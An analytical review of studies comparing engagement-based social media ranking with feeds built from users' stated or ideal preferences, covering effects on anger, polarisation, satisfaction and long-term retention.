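Researchers can test whether people want what an engaging feed shows them by asking them about the posts it selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), with 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the two sets mixed together in random order.

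The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

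Twitter's own experiments had already found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Overall, users also wanted to see the tweets it selected slightly more than those in the chronological feed. The chronological feed was therefore below the frontier on these two measures. But the political tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and readers wanted them less.

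Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, was less partisan and less hostile, and left readers happier.

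However, the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This matched what readers said they wanted, which included seeing less of the other side's views. Their opinions of either side did not differ significantly from those they formed after reading the algorithm's selection.

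Agan and colleagues found the opposite on Facebook, where users' stated preferences favoured friends of their own race less than the News Feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, whereas favouring one's own race is more of an impulse. If so, asking people what they want on reflection will reduce racial bias but preserve political bias.

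A simple change to how tied tweets are ordered may reduce the side effect. Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had ordered these at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile ones higher, hostility fell sharply and readers no longer saw more tweets from their own side. A platform that did this would be adding a goal of its own to its users' preferences, but only where those preferences didn't determine the order.

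The experiment provides little evidence of how much engagement a stated-preference feed would lose, because participants rated the tweets in a survey and never used the feed. Twitter's algorithm had also already chosen about half of the tweets that the feed could draw from. With Twitter's full supply, the feed might have included civil tweets from political opponents that people were glad to read.

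### Recommending what people would ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, measured both the cost and the benefit, though for a single article. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained two models on the answers, one to predict each kind of preference.

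The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Each saw posts of 42 articles and marked those they were inclined to read now or save for later. The models used this behaviour to recommend one of the ten remaining articles, and participants could accept it or take a random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that differences in reactions would not come from differences in who accepted the recommendation.

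The two models recommended different articles to 2,504 of the participants in the relevant groups. One model was more likely to recommend a story about a salacious paternity scandal, and the other an article with personal finance tips. Most of the ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
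| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Average monthly payment they would make | 1.84 | 2.19 |

The loss of 12 percentage points applies only to people for whom the models disagreed. If the experiment's three groups, one of which received random articles, were equal in size, that was about 58 per cent of people, and the average loss across everyone would be about 7 points.

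Whether people gained depends on the standard of welfare. They enjoyed the scandal more but thought the finance tips did them more good. Experienced well-being and considered preference conflict here, and the experiment can't settle which is the right standard. The result is encouraging for a platform that uses considered preference, because it suggests that a recommender can learn people's ideals from fairly ordinary behaviour once it has a sample of answers to train on.

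The forced reading makes the ideal recommendations look better than they might in use, because an article doesn't benefit someone who skips it. The acceptance rates were 40 per cent for the ideal recommendations and 52 per cent for the others. If skipping an article brings no benefit, each reading of an ideal article must bring more than 1.3 times the benefit of reading the other to leave users better off on average. The ratings don't show whether it does, because 3.91 on a seven-point scale doesn't necessarily represent 1.2 times the benefit of 3.20.

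The results for future use and payment suggest that a company might recover some of the lost clicks later. But they come from a questionnaire given after one article, and people who subscribe to a newspaper intending to read it don't always do so.

### Why short tests favour engagement

A company that tried ideal-preference recommendations would probably judge them by a test too short to show whether users returned more often. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Some also keep a random "holdback" group of users on the old version for six to twelve months and compare them with everyone else.

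An invented example shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. Suppose a platform removes some clickbait. Each user consumes 1 per cent less, but the share of users who leave each week falls from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. After two weeks, total weekly use is 0.8 per cent lower than it would have been without the change, which looks like a mistake. The gap closes around the tenth week, and after a year weekly use is 4.4 per cent higher.

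Short tests also measure engagement much more precisely than welfare. Cunningham and colleagues found that even large ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb used earlier for star ratings, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 survey answers for each version, and detecting half that effect takes about 26,000.

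The people running the tests may have their own reasons to prefer engagement. Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that company leaders care most about keeping users for the long run, but individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. A team that has to show results this quarter has little reason to wait ten weeks for a change to break even.

### The industry's evidence on quality

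Two published cases resemble the invented example. Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, including ones that demoted clickbait and pages built to carry adverts. After one month these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

The other case is YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which the company credited with a rise in watch time. Watch time fell by 0.5 per cent in the first three weeks, then recovered, and after three months was higher than in a holdback group. A company that stopped the test after three weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion even if it judged the change only by watch time.

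No independent researchers with access to the data have documented these cases. Facebook's one-month figure comes from an internal document, and the two-year result comes from a book by Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer quoted in a book by Doerr.

There is less evidence for the broader claim. Cunningham and colleagues drew much of their material from a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Participants generally believed that many kinds of quality measure significantly increase long-term retention. Several platforms also reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers had correlated with retention, though others had not. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this claim about surveys.

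The participants had seen experiments that outsiders can't, so their agreement is some evidence. But companies are more likely to keep and remember the quality measures that worked. "Quality" also covers many things, and a rule against spam may help retention even if a rule favouring educational videos would not.

Higher retention would not prove higher welfare, since people also return out of habit or because their friends are there. Facebook compared users who experienced its 2018 shift to "meaningful social interactions" with a group held back from the change for six months. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5 per cent higher with the change, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Narrower goals seem easier to reach. An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of users comparing themselves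 unfavourably with others by 2 per cent, though it had no effect on well-being.

### Re-ranking feeds from outside

Researchers no longer need a company's permission to test a different ranking. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepts posts on X before the user sees them, sends them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displays them in a new order.

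Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. In a six-month experiment around the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Three had won a competition among researchers. One added news from credible sources across the political spectrum, another showed posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and the third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value. The organisers supplied the other two. Both ranked constructive posts higher, and one also ranked toxic posts lower.

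Averaged over the five alternatives, active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The next table gives the effects on survey measures of polarisation and user experience, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less polarisation and a worse experience.

| | Polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| All five feeds together | −0.027 | −0.038 |
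| Constructive posts raised, toxic posts lowered | −0.042 | no significant fall |
| News added | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Stereotypes challenged | no significant change | −0.064 |

Polarisation, measured as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, fell by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing about two and a half years of the long-run increase in America. They found no effect on well-being.

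A platform that cares only about its users' welfare can't count all of this as a gain. Less polarisation may benefit the whole country, but users reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that people may find bad news and challenges to their beliefs unpleasant, or may miss the posts that the new ones replaced. The feed that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones looks best, because it reduced polarisation without detectable harm to users.

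The researchers conclude from the rise in time on X that we can't assume every platform is already at the point where doing more good for society would hurt its business. This is reasonable, but X may not be trying to maximise time on the desktop site. It ranks posts by a score that combines many predicted actions, and a feed that gains 19 seconds of reading could still lose replies or reposts. The experiment also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, or affect what creators posted.

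### Where the results conflict

The experiments on polarisation seem to disagree. The chronological feeds of 2020 had no detectable effect, and Stray and colleagues report that Gauthier and colleagues (2026) also found none when they switched X users between its algorithmic and chronological feeds. Yet Piccardi and colleagues reduced the gap in warmth by 2.1 points in ten days. This is partly because their feed moved hostile political posts down, whereas a chronological feed removes hostile posts only by accident. Earlier studies could also easily have missed an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations.

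A longer test doesn't always favour the feed that looks worse at first. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality measures suggests that a feed that initially lowers engagement can eventually raise it, but people with chronological feeds showed no sign of returning to their old level of use, even after years. One explanation is that removing clickbait takes away posts people click on but don't much value, while a chronological feed also buries posts they would have been glad to see. If that is right, an engagement loss that shrinks over several months is a better sign for a welfare objective than one that grows, although habit could produce either pattern.

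The finance tips and the added news both gave people worthier reading, but Khambatta's participants felt better off while Stray's reported worse experiences. Khambatta's participants each received one article, chosen to fit their own idea of what they should read. Stray's received news for months because researchers thought it would be good for them. The system matched the topics to their interests but did not ask whether they wanted more news.
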